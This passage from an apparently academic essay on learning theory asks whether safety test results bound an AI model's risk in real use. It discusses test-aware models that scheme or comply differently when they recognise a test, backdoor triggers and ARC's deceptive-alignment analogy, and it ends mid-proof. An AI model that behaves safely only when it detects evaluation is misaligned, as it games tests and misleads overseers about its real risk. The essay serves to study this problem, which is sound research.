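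Vishwarupe and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the same task in two contexts, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use. They call the difference the evaluation differential and subtract in the opposite direction, test minus deployment. They also require the scoring rule to give the same response the same score in both contexts, because otherwise a change in scoring could look like a change in the model. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and a developer claims it schemes in at most 10% of real use. If other evidence suggests that recognising tests suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the deployment rate is 25% and the claim is false, even though the test result seemed to support it.

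Even when the tasks are matched, the test prompts that the model mistakes for real ones may be the blandest rather than a random sample. Bland prompts would rarely cause a failure anywhere, so $b_E$ would then underestimate how often the model fails on typical prompts that it takes to be real.

### When tests make a model look worse

If $a$ exceeds $b$, the behaviour gap is negative and a test overstates the deployment risk. The last row of the table shows this case, where swapping the two failure rates swaps the two risks.

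Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found effects in both directions. They gave 35 open-weight models 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, with different framings. When the prompt described the situation as hypothetical, the compliance rate of one model, Qwen2-7B, rose by 30 points. The paper presents benchmark scores as overstating safety, but a test that looks hypothetical to Qwen2-7B would make the model seem more dangerous than it is.

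Other framings made the models more careful on average. The mean compliance rate was 18.0% for the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt stated that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it stated that the situation was real. If a model could only be in a "test" or a "real" state, its compliance rate on the original requests should have been a mixture of the two, between 12.2% and 13.2%. The two-state description is therefore a simplification, at least for explicit framings. Telling a model that it is being tested or that the situation is real also differs from the model reaching that conclusion by itself.

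The size of the gap also depends on what testers count as a failure. Nayan and colleagues ran a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on 2,587 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the task was real or hypothetical. Under the hypothetical framing, clear refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7%, while clear compliance hardly changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%. Most of the drop in refusals was matched by a rise in ambiguous answers. The framing therefore raised the failure rate by 5.8 points if anything short of a clear refusal counts as a failure, but by only 0.2 points if the count is limited to clear compliance.

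The two factors in the identity may also be related. The researchers looked at 15 correlations between their measures of evaluation awareness and found only one that was significant. Models that were better at detecting tests were less resistant to changes of framing, with a correlation of −0.79. This suggests that models with a large recognition advantage may also tend to have a large behaviour gap, in either direction. A correlation across models doesn't give the value of $b-a$ for any one of them, so testers would still have to measure it.

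### A model that remembers earlier prompts

Many AI systems keep information from one task to the next. *MemoryArena* (2026) is a benchmark of multi-session tasks that require agents to use what they learned earlier. When such a system is tested, its result on one prompt can depend on the prompts before it, so the proof of Hoeffding's inequality fails at the step that needs independence.

Suppose a model classifies each session as a test or not at the first prompt and keeps that classification throughout the session. It classifies half of all test sessions correctly. As before, it fails on 0.1% of prompts when it classifies the session as a test and on 20% when it doesn't, so its average failure rate over test sessions is about 10%. Testers who run 1,000 prompts in one session will measure either about 0.1% or about 20%, with the usual margin of 4.3 points. Neither range contains 10%, so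 the bound fails almost every time, although it should fail at most 5% of the time.

This bound is false even for the evaluation distribution. Adding prompts to the same session makes the problem worse, because the margin shrinks while the measured rate stays near 0.1% or 20%. Running 1,000 separate sessions with one prompt each would solve it, because the model's behavior would be set separately in each session. Testers can also run longer sessions and treat each session's failure rate as a single result, in which case $n$ is the number of sessions, not prompts.

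A weaker guarantee holds without any of these changes. Azuma's inequality, which gave the bounds for tokens without assuming independence, also applies here if testers draw each new prompt independently of what came before. With 95% probability, the measured failure rate is within 4.3 percentage points of the model's failure rate given its memory at each prompt, averaged over the session. In the example, that average is 0.1% or 20%. The guarantee applies only to the session that took place and doesn't predict what the model will do in a new one.

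Son, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, describe how memory distorted their own tests. Their system stored its reasoning on each question and retrieved it when a similar question came up. The store held 48,915 pieces of reasoning on 2,856 questions, and all 100 questions in one run they checked already had an entry. On the dataset where questions shared the most names and topics, scores rose with every repetition in all six groups of runs. Correcting the problem lowered the score on one dataset from 0.295 to 0.228. The usual way of calculating uncertainty from a single run gave about half the variation they found between repeated runs.

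The system was retrieving its own earlier conclusions, not recognizing a test. Within a single run, where the stored reasoning came from unrelated questions, the researchers found no measurable effect on accuracy. A test-aware model could be affected more easily, because even questions on unrelated subjects can all be evidence of a test. Someone who reads 500 artificial prompts in a row will probably suspect a test by the end, even if no single prompt looked suspicious alone. Most users never send such a sequence, so the recognition rate late in a long test session can be far higher than in real use.

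Clearing the memory before each prompt restores independence and limits the model to cues in the prompt. But if the product keeps its memory in real use, the testers have measured a different system. To include the effect of memory, they would need to sample whole histories of use and run the model through them, counting each history as one example.

### A model shaped by earlier test results

A developer who picks the best of 1,000 variants can list them before drawing the test prompts and use a union bound. If the developer instead retrains a model in response to its score and tests it again on the same prompts, no such list is possible, because the second model depends on the first result. Drawing new prompts for every round would avoid the problem.

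*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) began the general study of adaptive data analysis, in which an analyst chooses each new question about a dataset after seeing the answers to earlier ones. If the analyst fixes $m$ questions in advance, the number of examples needed to answer them all accurately grows only with the logarithm of $m$. If the analyst chooses them adaptively and receives the exact averages from the data, the number needed can grow in proportion to $m$, which is no better than collecting new data for every question. A single round of adaptation can cause a large error.

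The same group demonstrated this the following year in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015). They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by coin toss, so no rule could predict new labels with more than 50% accuracy. They used half of the examples for training and reserved the other half for testing, as a holdout set. An imaginary analyst then looked for variables that were correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, picked the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training half, and combined them into a simple rule. The rule scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout set. With 10,000 holdout examples and a rule fixed in advance, the margin would have been 1.4 points. The actual error was 13 points, because the analyst had already used the holdout set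 to choose the variables.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. In competitions on the website Kaggle, entrants see their scores on one test set throughout, and the organisers use another at the end. The 2014 paper reports that comparing the two often reveals substantial overfitting. Sculley and colleagues, most of whom work at Kaggle, cite later research that surprised them. It found that models' rankings on public competition data were a good guide to their rankings on private data, and that rankings on the image benchmark ImageNet held up well on new images despite years of reuse. However, a ranking can stay the same while every score drops, and a bound on the failure rate depends on accurate scores.

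### Counting what the developer could have learned

The union bound can still help if the developer learns little from each test. Suppose the developer tests ten models one after another on the same 1,000 prompts and learns only whether each one passed. The first model is fixed. There are two possible second models, one for each result, then four possible third models, and so on up to 512 possible tenth models. The developer could therefore have tested at most 1,023 models. A union bound over all of them gives a margin of 7.3 points, almost the same as for the best of 1,000 variants.

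If the developer instead sees the number of failures each time, each test has 1,001 possible answers, so there are about $10^{27}$ possible tenth models and the margin rises to 18 points. If the developer sees which prompts failed, each test has $2^{1000}$ possible answers, and the margin is 59 points for the second model and over 100 for the fourth. Random choices in training do not affect these figures as long as they are independent of the prompts.

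The 2015 paper proves the general rule that if the answers so far fit into $k$ bits, the chance that the next analysis goes wrong is at most $2^k$ times what it would have been on new data. The arithmetic is the same as in the bounds based on description length, except that the bits measure what the developer has learned about the test set rather than the size of the model.

The paper also describes Thresholdout, a reusable holdout procedure that gives the analyst only indirect access to the holdout set.

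1. The developer submits a model, and the procedure calculates its failure rate on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, to which the procedure adds some random noise, it returns the training rate. The developer learns only that the rates are close.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout rate with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
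4. When the budget runs out, the procedure stops answering.

The noise makes the procedure differentially private, which means that changing any one holdout example hardly changes the probability of any answer. A developer who sees only these answers can't fit a model closely to the particular examples in the holdout set. The number of models the procedure can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that not too many of them overfit the training data. In the coin-toss experiment, the procedure prevented the false 63% result. In a second experiment, where 20 of the variables carried some information about the label, the analyst still found a good rule.

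### Why capacity arguments can handle retraining

Dwork and colleagues wanted guarantees that hold whatever functions the analyst chooses. They note that if the functions come from a class of bounded complexity, such as one with a limited VC dimension, a large enough sample removes the problem. Uniform convergence covers every model in the class at once, so the guarantee holds whether the developer chose the final model in advance, after one test or after fifty rounds of retraining. Limiting capacity therefore remedies this kind of adaptation, though it requires a wider margin.

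New prompts from the same distribution would expose adaptation to the particular prompts in the sample. But a test-aware model responds to features that test prompts share, so its failure rate would be as low on new prompts from the evaluation distribution as it was on the old ones.

Suppose a model fails on 20% of inputs whether or not it thinks it is in a test. The developer trains it against test failures, using new prompts in every round. The trained model has the failure rates from the worked example, 0.1% when it thinks it is in a test and 20% when it doesn't, and the same ability to recognise tests. Its evaluation risk has fallen to 1.1%, which a new test will confirm, but its deployment risk has fallen only to 19.0%. More careful use of the holdout set would not have revealed this difference, because the developer already used it correctly.

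OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, studied training against scheming. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that this training reduced covert behaviour in tests but also made the models more aware of their situation. Part of the measured improvement may therefore come from the models getting better at recognising tests.

### Cues outside the recorded prompt

Testers might try to keep the model from recognizing a test by replaying a random sample of real user messages in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the outside world. The messages then have the same distribution in the test as in deployment, so a bound from the test seems to hold in deployment too.

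But besides the message, the model receives a system prompt from the developer, a list of tools and perhaps the date, and it may be able to look at files or contact websites. If the files are all an hour old and no website responds, the model can recognise the sandbox even if the message is natural. Volkswagen's software used this kind of cue when it checked the steering wheel, which wasn't part of the emissions test's speed profile.

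Let $u$ be the message and $c$ everything else that can affect the model's answer. The testers have matched the distribution of $u$, but the risk depends on the joint distribution of $(u,c)$. If they record only $u$, the model seems inconsistent, because it succeeds on a message in the sandbox and fails on the same message in use. They may attribute this to randomness in its answers. If they treat the whole pair as the input, they can see that a fixed model is responding to a cue in $c$. The bound holds for pairs in which $c$ includes the sandbox, and the gap identity applies with $q_T$ and $q_D$ calculated over pairs.

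Vishwarupe and colleagues define task and context separately, and they distinguish a changed response to the same task from distribution shift, which they define as a change in the inputs. This distinction depends on whether the context counts as part of the input. If the input is the task alone, the model's response to it has changed, but if the input includes the context, the distribution of inputs has changed. Both descriptions give the same failure rates, but only the second lets the ordinary statistics apply, and it shows that testers would have to match the context as well as the task.

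Matching the context is difficult because nobody has a complete list of cues. Sculley and colleagues describe a competition to find artificial signals in radio telescope recordings, in which the organisers accidentally gave away the answers. The organisers had processed the files in order of their correct answers, so entrants could read the answers from the timestamps. They had also carefully matched the averages and spread of the artificial signals to those of the real background, but they stored the two at different numerical precision, and that small difference was enough to tell them apart. These cues revealed the right answer rather than the presence of a test, but a model could recognise a test from equally small traces.

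Parts of the context are often the same for every prompt in a test run. If testers run 10,000 prompts in one sandbox on one day, they have tested only one sandbox and one date. If a model behaves differently after a certain date, a run that ends before then won't show it. If the context varies between runs and affects the model's behaviour, results within a run depend on each other, just as they do when a model remembers its first impression of a session. To learn how much the context matters, testers have to vary it and count contexts as well as prompts.

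Some tasks have no real context to match. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the examples of competitive benchmarks and scenarios that red-teamers (testers who try to provoke failures) design for one evaluation. If a task exists only as a test, then $q_D$ and the model's failure rate on that task in deployment are undefined.

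## Whether a limit on capacity excludes test-dependent behaviour

A model needs little extra capacity, as measured by VC dimension, to behave one way in tests and another way in use. A developer might hope to exclude such models by training only within a low-capacity class, too simple to contain the second behaviour, because they have to hold two behaviours and a means of choosing between them.

### The capacity of a switching model

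Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a class of yes/no functions with VC dimension $d$, and let $t$ be one fixed detector that labels every input "test" or "real". Any two functions $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the class combine into a switching model:

$$s(x)=\begin{cases}h_1(x)&\text{if } t(x)=\text{test}\\ h_2(x)&\text{if } t(x)=\text{real.}\end{cases}$$

The class of all such models has a VC dimension of at most $2d$. If the switching models can label a set of inputs in every possible way, then $\mathcal{H}$ alone can produce every labelling of the inputs that the detector classifies as tests, because only $h_1$ affects those labels. The set therefore contains at most $d$ such inputs. By the same argument with $h_2$, it contains at most $d$ inputs that the detector classifies as real.

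Some switches need no extra capacity. If $h_2$ is always the same function, such as "comply with every request", it adds no new labellings, and the VC dimension stays at $d$ or below. By this measure, a class of models that follow an elaborate policy in tests and the same fixed function everywhere else has no more capacity than the class of policies alone.

Training might produce any of many detectors, so the calculation has to cover all of them. Aaronson and colleagues prove a lemma for this kind of case. If $M$ classes each have a VC dimension of at most $d$, their union has a VC dimension of at most $4d+10\ln M$. The proof supposes that the union can label $D$ inputs in all $2^D$ ways. At least one of the $M$ classes must then produce $2^D/M$ of the labellings by itself, and Sauer's lemma allows this only if $D$ is not far above $2d$. For switching models, each detector gives a class of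 VC dimension at most $2d$, so the union over $M$ detectors has a VC dimension of at most

$$8d+10\ln M.$$

With $d=1{,}000$ and a million possible detectors, this comes to about 8,140. The choice among a million detectors accounts for only 138 of that, and allowing a billion would add another 69. Much of the rest comes from the end of the proof, which rounds up to get a simpler formula. Without that rounding, the figure is about 4,720.

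The VC bound needs about 4 million independent examples for a five-point margin when the VC dimension is 1,000, and about 32.5 million when it is 8,140. A developer who can't collect that many might choose a tighter limit on capacity. But the limit would exclude every combination of two full behaviours only if it were less than about twice the capacity that one good behaviour requires, and nobody knows that figure for a language model to within a factor of two. A general-purpose model also has to treat a request for code differently from a request for a recipe, and a class that can make thousands of such distinctions can also distinguish tests from ordinary use.

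Testers learn nothing about $h_2$ from a larger sample if the detector is perfect, and little if it is nearly perfect. If the detector mistakes 5% of test prompts for real ones and $h_2$ fails on 5% of those, the failures add only 0.25 percentage points to the overall failure rate, so testers need roughly 20 times as many prompts to detect them. Aaronson and colleagues also prove a general theorem for distributions that partly overlap like this.

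### Simple classes can contain switching models

VC dimension measures the capacity of a class of functions, and a class that contains only one function has a VC dimension of 0, whatever that function does. A developer could define a class whose only member is an elaborate model that behaves differently when tested, and that class would have the lowest possible capacity.

In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg discusses the mismatch between capacity and simplicity. He quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who in 1978 linked the credibility of hypotheses to their simplicity but added that simplicity played only an incidental role, since an arbitrary set with the same number of hypotheses would have given identical results. Hypotheses that look simple can also form a class with high capacity. The curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have a single adjustable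 number, $\alpha$, but their VC dimension is infinite, because some choice of $\alpha$ will separate any number of suitably placed points in any way one likes.

A small example shows why capacity can't distinguish models that behave differently when tested from those that don't. Suppose a model receives only two facts about a prompt, whether the request is harmful and whether the prompt looks like a test. Consider two classes of four rules each.

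| Class | Rules in it | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Refuse always; refuse never; refuse if harmful; refuse if harmless | 2 |
| Switching | Refuse always; refuse never; refuse if harmful in a test or harmless in real use; refuse if harmless in a test or harmful in real use | 2 |

The third rule in the switching class refuses every harmful request in tests, but in real use it refuses harmless requests and answers harmful ones. Swapping the words "harmful" and "harmless" for real prompts only turns the steady class into the switching class. Renaming inputs does not change the VC dimension, so it is the same for both classes.

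### The classifier and the red pixel

Aaronson and colleagues start from a similar example. A neural network is trained to tell cats from dogs on images whose top-left pixel happens to be red. People would expect it to still work on an image where that pixel is yellow, but the classical theorems don't guarantee this. Let $x$ be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let $y$ be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The network may have learned $x$, or it may have learned $x\oplus y$ ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of $x$ and $y$ is 1. Both functions fit the training images perfectly, and a network can represent one almost as easily as the other. If it learned $x\oplus y$, it will call every cat a dog and every dog a cat when the pixel is yellow.

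If the pixel stands for a test cue, this is the third rule in the switching class. The paper lists AI alignment as one of its motivations but doesn't discuss models that recognise tests.

Its proposed remedy is sparsity. Each input has $n$ features, and a model is $k$-sparse if its output depends on at most $k$ of them. Let $f$ be the correct rule and $h$ the learned model, both $k$-sparse, and let $\mathcal{H}_k$ be the class of functions that a model may apply to its $k$ chosen features. The theorem requires

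$$m\ge C\,\frac{\mathrm{VCdim}(\mathcal{H}_k)+k\ln n}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon}$$

examples, drawn independently from the training distribution, where $C$ is a constant. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $k$-sparse model that labels all of them correctly has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$. This holds on the training distribution and on any other distribution that gives the same joint probabilities to the features that $f$ or $h$ uses. There are at most $2k$ of these features, and all the others may change in any way. The two distributions may even have no inputs in common.

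The term $k\ln n$ arises because we don't know in advance which features matter. There are at most $n^k$ ways to choose them, but by the lemma about unions, the bound grows only with the logarithm of this number, as it did for the million detectors. If a model may use ten of 10,000 features, choosing them adds at most about 920 to the VC dimension.

Whether $h$ and $f$ agree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If those features have the same joint distribution in both settings, $h$ and $f$ disagree equally often in both. The theorem of Blumer and colleagues limits how often they disagree in training, so the same limit applies in the other setting.

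The matching condition fails if $h$ uses a test cue, because the cue is then one of the features that must match, and it is common in tests but rare in deployment. Matching only the features that the correct rule uses isn't enough, as the paper shows with the same kind of counterexample. If the correct rule is $x_1$ and the irrelevant feature $x_2$ is 0 throughout training, then $x_1\oplus x_2$ fits perfectly but is always wrong when $x_2$ is 1. The guarantee therefore covers different distributions for different models. A model that ignores the cue keeps its low error rate in deployment, but this isn't guaranteed for a model that uses the cue, even though both have the same test results. Testers who see only inputs and outputs don't know which features a model uses.

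### When a limit on features would help

A limit on the number of features, unlike a limit on VC dimension, can exclude test-dependent behaviour. If the correct rule needs one feature and each model in the class can use only one, no model can use both that feature and a test cue. The steady class above satisfies this limit, but the switching class doesn't.

However, the limit has to be tight. If the correct rule needs three features and the class allows ten, a rule in the class can use the other seven to detect tests. Nobody has a list of the features a language model needs to behave safely, and some of them may also be test cues. For example, a careful assistant should respond differently to requests about real and invented patients, and invented patients are common in tests.

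Aaronson and colleagues tested the idea on US census data. They trained models on about 81,000 people in California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then applied the models to about 59,000 people in Texas. They penalised non-zero weights to control how many of the 711 data columns each model used. Accuracy on Texans peaked at 86.8% with about 100 columns. With about 600 columns it fell to 85.4%, although accuracy on Californians outside the training data rose slightly, from 87.5% to 87.7%. The models with more columns used ones whose distribution differed more between the two states. The researchers treat this as an association, not a check of the theorem, because they compared the columns one at a time and don't know which features the true rule uses. The 1.4-point loss on Texans is also much smaller than the loss that would result from a rule reversing itself.

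Sparsity also depends on which quantities count as features. A neural network typically mixes its inputs in its first layer, so a model that relies on one internal quantity may depend on thousands of input features. The paper extends the theorem to models that depend on a few weighted sums of the inputs, whatever the weights. The result no longer depends on the original list of features, but its capacity term is harder to control. Applying one fixed function that alternates between 0 and 1 to every possible weighted sum gives a class with infinite VC dimension, even though the function alone has VC dimension 0. The dimension stays finite for common kinds of network, and it grows in proportion to the number of inputs when the number of sums is small and fixed. The matching condition then applies to the weighted sums, so a model that computes a "looks like a test" score as one of its sums still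 violates the condition.

### Hidden triggers

In one setting, low capacity does help against models that misbehave on special inputs. A backdoor is a modification that makes a model behave differently when an input contains a secret trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, 2024) studies the conditions under which a defender can detect the trigger as it arrives. It models the problem as a game over a class $\mathcal{F}$ of yes/no functions.

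1. An attacker who knows the defender's method chooses an input distribution $D$ and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs from $D$.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender, who can read the function's full description and draw further labelled examples from it, must say which pair it is.

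With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta\big(\mathrm{VCdim}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon\big)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". As the class grows, the defender's chance approaches certainty if, and only if, $\varepsilon$ becomes negligible compared with $1/\mathrm{VCdim}(\mathcal{F})$. For a class of VC dimension 1,000, a backdoor that changes one output in a million leaves the defender a chance of error of the order of 0.1%. A backdoor that changes one in a thousand may leave nothing better than a guess.

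The defender wins by predicting the original function's output. A learning method from the 1990s predicts a function's value on a new random input with an error rate of at most $d/m$, given $m-1$ examples of its values, where $d$ is the VC dimension. The defender applies it to examples from the function at hand, which may be the backdoored one. The sample must be large enough for an accurate prediction but small enough to probably contain none of the rare inputs on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ. With $d=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, about 30,000 examples are enough. The prediction is then wrong at most 3.3% of the time, and the sample contains a misleading example at most 3% of the time. The defender repeats the procedure with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions and raises the alarm if the result differs from the function's actual output.

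If $\varepsilon$ is as large as $1/d$, no sample size meets both requirements. The attacker can take $d$ inputs that the class can label in every possible way, choose a labelling at random and change only the trigger's label. The altered labelling is exactly as random as the original, so it gives the defender no evidence of the change.

The guarantee depends on the trigger being random. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that disagree on some input, use that input as the trigger, and call either function the original. The guarantee also fails if attackers see the random trigger before they choose $f$. Christiano and colleagues give the example of functions that output 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others, a class of VC dimension 1. The attacker picks an original function that outputs 1 at the trigger and a backdoored function that outputs 1 at some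 other input. What the defender sees is then equally likely whichever way the coin lands, so no method wins more than half the time.

Limits on computing time also matter. The researchers show that if a fast method can learn a class, a fast method can also defend it. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no fast defence exists for the class of all circuits of moderate size, and such circuits can express roughly what neural networks can.

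### ARC's analogy with deceptive models

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* connects this game to AI models that behave well only during training or checks. It compares a backdoored function to a deceptively aligned model, which performs well in training so that it can act differently later. The trigger corresponds to any clue that training is over.

At first the theorem seems to favour the defender. If the amount of training data grows in proportion to the model's size, ordinary training would reveal and remove the differences between the deceptive model and a well-behaved one whenever they occurred on more than about $1/\mathrm{VCdim}$ of training inputs. Any differences that survived training would be rare enough for the defence to work.

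ARC doubts that the defence would carry over to deceptive models, because the clue that triggers such a model depends on the model's own reasoning about its situation and is not drawn at random. Training fresh copies may also recreate the problem that produced the deceptive model. ARC does not trust other ways of favouring simple models either. A model that reasons from goals to actions may use a more general strategy than one with many separate habits, and a preference for simplicity could then favour the deceptive model.

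The worked example of a model that fails on 1.1% of test inputs and 19.0% of deployment inputs illustrates the difficulty. If $D$ is the evaluation distribution, the inputs that trigger the bad behaviour are mostly deployment inputs, which are not random draws from $D$, so the error rate given for the defender's reconstruction does not apply to them. If $D$ is the deployment distribution, the triggers are random draws, but the model differs on 19% of inputs from one that never fails. For a class of VC dimension $d = 1{,}000$, that is about 190 times $1/d$, far outside the range in which the theorem helps.

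### Green, grue and "safe if examined"

A tester who concludes that a model is safe in use because it passed its tests faces a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain future date, and blue otherwise. The examined emeralds are therefore grue as well as green. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first implies that emeralds not examined before that date are green, and the second implies that they are blue.

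"Safe if examined, otherwise not" has the same logical form as Goodman's "grue". A model that passes every test fits this description as well as it fits "safe", whether it has passed 1,000 tests or a million. Goodman was asking what justifies our confidence that emeralds are green. Nobody seriously suspects that they are grue, because an emerald has no way to respond to being examined. Volkswagen's diesel cars did have a way to respond, and they ran clean only when tested.

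Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the vocabulary. "Green" seems simpler to us because we define "grue" using an arbitrary date. "Bleen" means blue if examined before that date and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise". To them, "green" would seem to be the word that depends on an arbitrary date.

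Aaronson and colleagues use sparsity, a preference for hypotheses that depend on fewer features, to favour green over grue. They use a version of grue that depends only on the date, and describe each observation by two features, the time and whether the stone is an emerald or a sapphire. The green hypothesis uses only the kind of stone, while the grue hypothesis needs both features. This settles the matter if the world comes already divided into features, which the paper states as a premise. Goodman's speakers could reject that premise and take "emerald before the date or sapphire after it" as a basic feature. The grue hypothesis would then depend on one feature and the green hypothesis on two.

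### VC theory as an answer to the problem of induction

Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni argued in *Reliable Reasoning* (2007) that VC theory answers a version of the problem of induction, the question of which methods of inference are reliable and under what conditions. In VC theory, a method is reliable if, given enough examples, it will probably choose a rule nearly as good as the best in its class, whatever distribution the examples come from. A result that textbooks call the theory's fundamental theorem shows that, for yes/no rules, such a method exists if and only if the class has finite VC dimension. Harman and Kulkarni declined to call this requirement a preference for simplicity, partly because of the sine curves, and regarded VC dimension as an alternative to simplicity.

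A method that penalises capacity will choose "emeralds are always green" over "emeralds are green until date $T$, then blue" for as long as the first hypothesis fits the data. The first hypothesis alone forms a class of VC dimension 0. The second, with any $T$ allowed, forms a class of VC dimension 1, because $T$ can be chosen to make any one emerald either colour, but not to make an earlier emerald blue and a later one green.

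Formal learning theory, a separate branch that studies whether and how quickly a method reaches the truth as evidence accumulates, reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. Someone who assumes that emeralds are always green has to change her mind at most once, when she sees the first blue one, whereas someone who expects them to turn blue in 2030 may have to change his mind then and again later. In 2009, Daniel Steel compared the two theories and showed that they recommend the same choice in a family of problems that includes Goodman's riddle.

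This agreement gives a tester only limited reassurance. The advice to assume that emeralds are green and revise at the first blue one works well if a blue emerald does no damage and somebody is sure to see it. But a deployed model's first failure may be what the test was meant to prevent, and if nobody notices the failure, nobody will revise the assumption. Harman and Kulkarni's answer also assumes that later cases come from the same distribution as the sample, which is what the tester needs to establish for a model that responds to being examined.

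*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* reports a related objection from Kevin Kelly, a formal learning theorist. People form beliefs in order to act, and their actions can change the distribution from which they learned. Releasing a model because it passed its tests is such an action, since it replaces testers' prompts with users' prompts. Sterkenburg accepts the point but treats it as a limit on the theory's scope rather than an error in it.

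### A justification relative to the chosen class

Sterkenburg thinks the theory can justify a method only relative to a class of rules. The method he considers takes a sample and a class, and picks the rule in the class that makes the fewest errors on the sample. The fundamental theorem shows that, for any class of finite VC dimension, this method does well compared with the best rule in the class. The theory also gives a reason to prefer simpler classes, because a lower VC dimension gives a stronger guarantee. But it can't show that the chosen class contains a good rule. "No free lunch" theorems show that for every class there are distributions on which all its rules do badly while another class contains a good one. He finds this acceptable because people always start an inquiry with some beliefs they don't doubt, and it is worth knowing how to proceed from them.

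A tester who considers only steady hypotheses, under which the model behaves the same in tests and in use, can thus soundly infer which of them is best. But by leaving out switching hypotheses, under which its behaviour differs, the tester assumes that the model isn't test-aware, and the theory doesn't support that assumption.

The 2026 sequel to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* considers the less drastic option of keeping complex hypotheses but ranking them lower. The researcher orders hypothesis classes by increasing VC dimension, and the method minimises the number of errors plus a penalty that grows with the VC dimension of the class. Machine-learning researchers call this regularisation. An obvious objection is that the method is circular, since preferring simple hypotheses seems to help only if the world is simple. The philosopher John Norton holds that talk of simplicity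 merely stands in for background facts of this kind.

Sterkenburg replies that regularisation is a strategy, which can be clever or foolish but not true or false. Suppose there are 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. If the best rule is in the 25th class, the margin at 95% confidence is about 44% smaller than without the ordering. If it is only in the last class, the margin is about 2% larger. The possible gain is therefore much larger than the possible loss, and a researcher who has ordered the classes badly will usually find out, because the chosen rule will make many errors on the sample or come from a class far down the list.

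Ranking classes of hypotheses and preferring the earlier ones does not guard against test-dependent behaviour. Suppose a tester places hypotheses that the model behaves consistently in the first class, and hypotheses that it behaves differently when tested in the second. If the model is safe only when tested, the hypothesis that it is always safe still fits every test result, so the method wrongly selects that hypothesis from the first class. Sterkenburg confines his argument to a stable distribution and does not discuss models that recognise tests, though he notes that a change of distribution after learning calls the definition of the risk into question.

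The theory also doesn't require the tester to rank steady hypotheses first. Another tester could rank the switching ones first, and the same theorems would hold with the penalties exchanged. As the steady and switching rules for refusing requests showed, the VC dimension doesn't determine which order is better. It doesn't depend on how the hypotheses are described, which Sterkenburg counts as a strength, and relabelling the inputs one for one doesn't change it either. Steel noted that it does, however, depend on what counts as a single observation. Treating each pair of observations as one lowers the VC dimension, but it also shrinks the sample.

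Sparsity distinguishes a steady rule from a switching one, but only relative to a list of features. If "harmful in a test or harmless in real use" counts as one basic feature, a rule that refuses harmful requests in tests and only harmless ones in real use is as sparse as a rule that refuses harmful requests everywhere. People would never choose such a feature, but a neural network forms its own features in training. If both kinds of feature fit the training data equally well, test results can't show which kind the network formed.

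## Bounds that allow tests and deployment to differ

Test results alone can't show which rule a model follows outside the test, so any bound on deployment risk needs extra information about how the evaluation and deployment distributions are related. Domain adaptation is the branch of learning theory that studies how much such information helps. It usually deals with a model trained in one setting, called the source, and used in another, called the target. For example, a spam filter might learn from existing users' email and then have to work for a new user. In this section, the source is the evaluation distribution and the target is the deployment distribution.

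The simplest link between the two is the total variation distance $V$, the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event. If the input includes everything that can affect the model's answer, then a given input causes a failure with the same probability wherever it comes from. In that case

$$R_D(f)\le R_E(f)+V.$$

This holds for any fixed model, including a test-aware one. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a version for trained models, with an extra term for cases where the correct answers differ between testing and deployment.

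*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) identifies two drawbacks of such bounds. Nobody can estimate $V$ accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and $V$ includes every difference between the distributions, even those that no model in the class could respond to.

### The domain-adaptation bound

Ben-David and colleagues replace $V$ with a quantity that depends on the class of models. Suppose each model answers yes or no, for instance "refuse" or "comply", and fails when its answer is wrong. Any two models disagree on some set of inputs. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the class, between how often a pair disagrees in tests and how often it disagrees in deployment. (The paper uses twice this number and calls it a divergence.) Every model in the class then satisfies

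$$R_D(f)\le R_E(f)+\Delta+\lambda.$$

Tests estimate $R_E(f)$, the evaluation (or source) risk. The divergence term $\Delta$ measures how well the two distributions can be told apart using the sets of inputs on which two models in the class disagree. The best joint error, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of evaluation risk and deployment risk that any single model in the class achieves. Nobody can measure $\lambda$ without correct answers for deployment inputs, so treating it as small means assuming that some model in the class does well in both settings.

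The proof takes three steps. Let $f^*$ be the model with the best joint error.

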